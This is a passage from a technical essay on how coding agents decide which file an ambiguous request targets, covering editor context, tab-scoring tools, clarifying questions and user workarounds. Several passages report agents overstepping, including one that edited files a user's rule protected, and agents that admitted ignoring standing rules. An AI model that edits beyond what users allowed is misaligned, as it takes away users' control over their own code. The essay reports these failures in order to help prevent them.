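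A harness could keep a separate history for each chat instead. A new chat would start with only the active file, and the list would grow as the user opened other files. This would have kept qrs-plan.md, the closed plan from A_K2's previous chat, off the list. The harness could also rank files that the agent has read or edited in the current chat above the others. In the refund.py case, that file would then come before staging_config.py, even though the user focused staging_config.py more recently.

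Users who start a new chat to continue the same work, perhaps because the old one has become too long, would lose a history that was still relevant. A button that carries the list over would solve this, but users would have to learn another control.

Alternatively, the harness could send editor state only when the agent requests it. Claude Code already handles errors and warnings this way. In an example from The Prompt Shelf's *Claude Code VS Code IDE extension MCP 2026*, a user asks the agent to fix the TypeScript errors in auth.ts, and the agent calls a tool that fetches the errors from the editor.

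Cursor has done something similar with long command output and chat history. According to TestingCatalog's *Cursor rolls out dynamic context discovery for coding agents*, Cursor saves both as files, and the agent retrieves the parts it needs. The announcement doesn't mention editor state. *Restrict editing to files open in the IDE*, written by a user in October 2025, concludes from repeated tests that the agent had no way to look up the full list of open tabs.

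An agent with a tool for checking the editor's state could respond to "fix this" by looking up what the user had selected. If the user said "now add logging" late in a conversation about refund.py, the agent could skip the check, which would keep an unrelated open file such as staging_config.py out of the prompt. But an agent that failed to check when it should would search the codebase for something already on the screen, as Cursor 1.4.3 reportedly did.

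Timing could also cause errors. The user may send "fix this" and click on another file before the agent checks the editor. The harness should save the editor state when the user presses Enter and give the agent that copy.

### Scoring the open tabs

A harness could also keep all the tabs in view but filter out those that seem irrelevant. Farajijobehdar, Köseoğlu Sarı and colleagues (2026), in *Tokalator*, describe a VS Code extension that scores each open tab from 0 to 1 and offers to close the low scorers. Its main purpose is to save tokens, but a tab that wastes tokens can also mislead an agent. The score is

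R = 0.25 × language + 0.30 × import + 0.20 × path + 0.15 × recency + 0.10 × diagnostics

Each of the five signals compares the tab with the active file or reports something about the tab itself:

- Language is 1 if the tab is in the same programming language as the active file, and 0 otherwise.
- Import is 1 if the active file imports the tab's file.
- Path is the share of the folder path that the two files have in common.
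- Recency is 1 if someone edited the file in the last two minutes, 0.53 if in the last ten, and 0 otherwise.
- Diagnostics is 1 if the editor reports errors or warnings in the file.

Tokalator flags tabs that score below 0.3 as distractors, and its "optimize" command closes them. Scoring 30 tabs takes less than five milliseconds because it doesn't call a language model.

Suppose a user has a file open that is unrelated to the task but is in the same language as the active file, shares three quarters of its path, and changed a minute ago. Tokalator would give it a score of 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.55 and keep it open. Suppose the task also depends on an open configuration file that is in another format and shares only a quarter of the path. That file would score 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, so Tokalator would close it.

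A file the user is clearly working on can score below the threshold. If the user edited a JSON file a minute ago and the editor shows an error in it, the file scores 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, and Tokalator closes it unless it also shares part of its path with the active file. Users can prevent this by pinning a file, which sets its score to 1.

The active file also always scores 1, so the method can't detect when that file is misleading. It may make matters worse, because it scores the other tabs against the active file. Suppose staging_config.py is active and refund.py is in a separate folder tree. refund.py scores 0.25 because both are Python files. The settings file doesn't import the refund code, so that score rises no further unless refund.py was edited recently or contains errors. If the user and the agent have discussed the bug for more than ten minutes without changing refund.py, Tokalator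 would close it and keep staging_config.py.

Scoring the open tabs against the files discussed in the chat would avoid this. Low-scoring tabs could stay open in the editor but be left out of the prompt, so users who keep tabs as reminders would not lose them.

In one example, Farajijobehdar and colleagues describe a project with 23 open tabs, 12 of them configuration files with scores below 0.3. Closing those 12 cut the estimated context by about 21%, from 85,200 tokens to 67,200. The estimate assumes that the whole text of every open tab goes to the model, which the researchers call an upper bound. For an agent that receives only paths, at roughly 15 tokens each, closing the 12 tabs would save about 180 tokens.

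The evidence that the scores pick out the right tabs comes from a survey of 50 software engineers who had used Tokalator for at least a day. Of these, 46 said they would have closed the flagged tabs themselves, and none reported that it had flagged a tab they needed.

The survey is weak evidence for Tokalator because the engineers had volunteered, and each gave one overall answer instead of judging individual tabs. A developer might be happy to close a settings file that the agent still needs. The survey also didn't ask about irrelevant tabs that Tokalator had kept, or check whether the agent made fewer mistakes afterward. The researchers acknowledge that they chose Tokalator's weights by reasoning instead of fitting them to data, and that the person who chose them also observed participants. They had begun but not finished a controlled experiment with 20 to 30 people.

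In the same survey, 82% of respondents said the feature they valued most was a command that previews the token cost of the next message. Users seem to want to see what they are about to send, at least when it costs them money.

### Choosing and naming the target

A model could be trained to use editor state, such as open tabs, only as a last resort, after looking for a file named in the message and then for the file the conversation is about. Cursor's staff say that explicit context takes priority over the list of open and recent files. In the puzzle experiments by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the player's words were also a better guide to the player's goal than the moves were.

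A fixed order would sometimes fail, though. If the user highlights a function in invoice.py and types "fix this", the highlight should outweigh an hour of conversation about refund.py. The order is therefore only a starting point, and the model still has to judge how well each file fits the request.

Reading before editing is safer because it takes seconds and changes nothing. Premature editing was the most common failure in IDE-Bench, though that doesn't prove that more reading would have made those runs succeed, since weaker models also fail for other reasons. Reading the wrong file also adds its contents to the prompt, which may distract the model. An agent should therefore start with the file it thinks the user most likely means.

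The agent can also say what it will change before it starts, for instance "I'll add log messages to refund.py", so that a user who is watching can stop it. In Claude Code's Plan mode, the agent describes what it will do and waits for approval, and VS Code opens the plan as a document that the user can comment on.

Waiting for approval slows the work, and vendors have been moving away from it. In Claude Code 2.1.283 and later, the built-in starting mode is Auto, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews most actions. A classifier that looks for dangerous actions probably wouldn't stop the agent from adding a harmless logging block to the wrong settings file.

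Making changes easier to undo can reduce the harm when an agent misreads what the user wants. Anthropic's extension saves checkpoints, so a user can return the code to its state before a given message and keep the conversation. But according to Anthropic's release notes from October 2026, this doesn't undo changes the agent made with shell commands, so it helps to check the list of changed files after rewinding.

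### Asking the user

When two files are about equally likely to be the one the user means, the agent can ask which one if that would take less effort than the expected cleanup from guessing. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which coding agents received real bug reports with details removed and could question a simulated user who had the full versions. The agents solved up to 74% more tasks than when they worked from the shortened reports alone.

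The same models often failed to distinguish complete reports from incomplete ones, so they had trouble detecting when a question was needed. The simulated user lost no time by answering, so the experiment measured the benefit of questions but not the time they take from a real user. The details missing from the reports were about the bug, not about which of two open files the user meant.

In 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked less often as they put in more effort. In tests by Qu and colleagues the same year, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached far less when its harness stopped to ask before continuing, which suggests that a harness can compensate for a model's lack of caution.

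Asking too many questions is also a problem. *Compare Versions*, an unofficial copy of Claude Code's release notes, records a change that reserves multiple-choice questions for decisions the agent can't make itself. Before that, the agent sometimes asked when it already had enough context. The change should save users time if the agent judges its own uncertainty well, but an agent that is wrongly sure an open tab is the target will edit the wrong file without asking.

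Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude gives general guidance on inferring intent. It says that Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. In one of its examples, a user who asks for one bug to be fixed probably wants all of their code to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them.

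OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, similarly tells them to follow explicit instructions and reasonably address implied intent without overstepping. By default, models should also treat instructions inside attached files and tool output as information rather than orders. Under that default, an agent could read a plan for future work that is open in the editor, but the user would still have to ask for the work.

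Neither document appears to specify how much weight an open tab deserves. Both describe the developers' aims, so they aren't evidence of how the models behave.

### What users can do now

Naming the file is the simplest workaround. "Now add logging to refund.py" takes a second longer to type and makes the target clear. An @-mention is less likely to confuse files with similar names, and in Claude Code it also makes the agent read the file. Naming the file doesn't specify the scope of the change, so a user who wants only a few log messages still has to say so.

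Users can't always name the file, because finding it may be part of the job. The developers who opened PencilPaint to fix the yellow bug would have named the wrong file. In such cases it is better to describe the fault and tell the agent that the location is unknown.

Cursor's staff also suggest closing unrelated tabs, or switching to a relevant file before sending a message. Switching is quicker and probably works better, since a closed file can stay on Cursor's list of recently viewed files. A user who has just looked at staging_config.py can click on refund.py before typing the request.

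Staff said the cleanest fix for the user with two investigations was to open each one in its own window, because a chat in one window doesn't receive the files open in another. But someone in A_K2's thread objected that isolated workspaces would spoil the experience of using the editor, and people who move between related projects all day would have to manage many windows. Separate windows also may not work in every product, since the Antigravity user who reported mismatched projects had them open in two windows.

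The remaining suggestion is a standing rule telling the agent to consider open or focused files only when the user explicitly refers to them. Staff proposed this rule and described it as a soft nudge. They had at first told A_K2 that a rule wouldn't help, because it can't keep the list of open files out of the prompt, but they later recommended one.

Users report mixed results at best. A_K2 wrote that agents usually said no or only partly when asked at the end of a session whether they had followed the rules. An agent's report about itself is weak evidence, but the user of Cursor 1.7.46 could see that the agent had broken the rule against editing closed files. Staff replied that rules are guidance, not hard constraints.

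An agent that follows the proposed rule strictly may also fail to act on "fix this", because the user hasn't named the open file. The rule could be narrowed so that the agent uses the open file when the user writes "this" or "here", and otherwise names its target before editing. Nobody appears to have tested either version.

Users who need a guarantee have to use something the software enforces. Cursor's staff advised one user to list protected files in .cursorignore, which denies the agent access to them. The user had already tried this with node_modules, the folder that holds a JavaScript project's installed packages. The agent then couldn't see which version of a package the project used, and said correct code was wrong.

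This user wanted the agent to read the configuration files but not change them. Claude Code's separate deny rules for reading and editing suit this better. Since October 30, 2026, Claude Code has also had a setting that blocks its file-editing tools from any path outside the working folders. That would prevent some edits to the wrong project, but not an edit to staging_config.py, which is in the same project as refund.py.

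### The refund.py request, handled well

Suppose the user ignores this advice, leaves staging_config.py as the active tab and types "now add logging". With the invented figures from earlier, the agent is 75% confident that the user means refund.py, below the 90% it needs to edit without asking.

The agent can read before it decides. It opens refund.py and finds no log messages. It searches for how the project writes logs and finds an example in audit_log.py. Then it looks at staging_config.py, which already has a complete logging section.

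If that combination is ten times as likely when the user means refund.py, the odds rise from 3:1 to 30:1. The agent is now about 97% confident, so it can go ahead. It writes, "I'll log the start, success and failure of each refund in refund.py, and leave staging_config.py as it is." The user can object, but doesn't have to do anything if the agent is right.

The agent then adds the log messages in the style of audit_log.py, runs the tests and lists the one file it changed. It doesn't add logging to invoice.py or payout.py, even if the user looked at them recently, though it may mention that those files have no logging.

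If refund.py had already contained log messages and staging_config.py had an empty logging section, the files would have supported the other interpretation, and reading them would have left the agent less sure. It should then ask, "Do you want more log messages in refund.py, or the logging settings filled in for staging?" The user can answer that in one word, whereas "Could you clarify your request?" would make them work out what the agent had misunderstood.

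If the user had clicked inside that empty section and typed "now add logging here", the agent should edit staging_config.py without asking.
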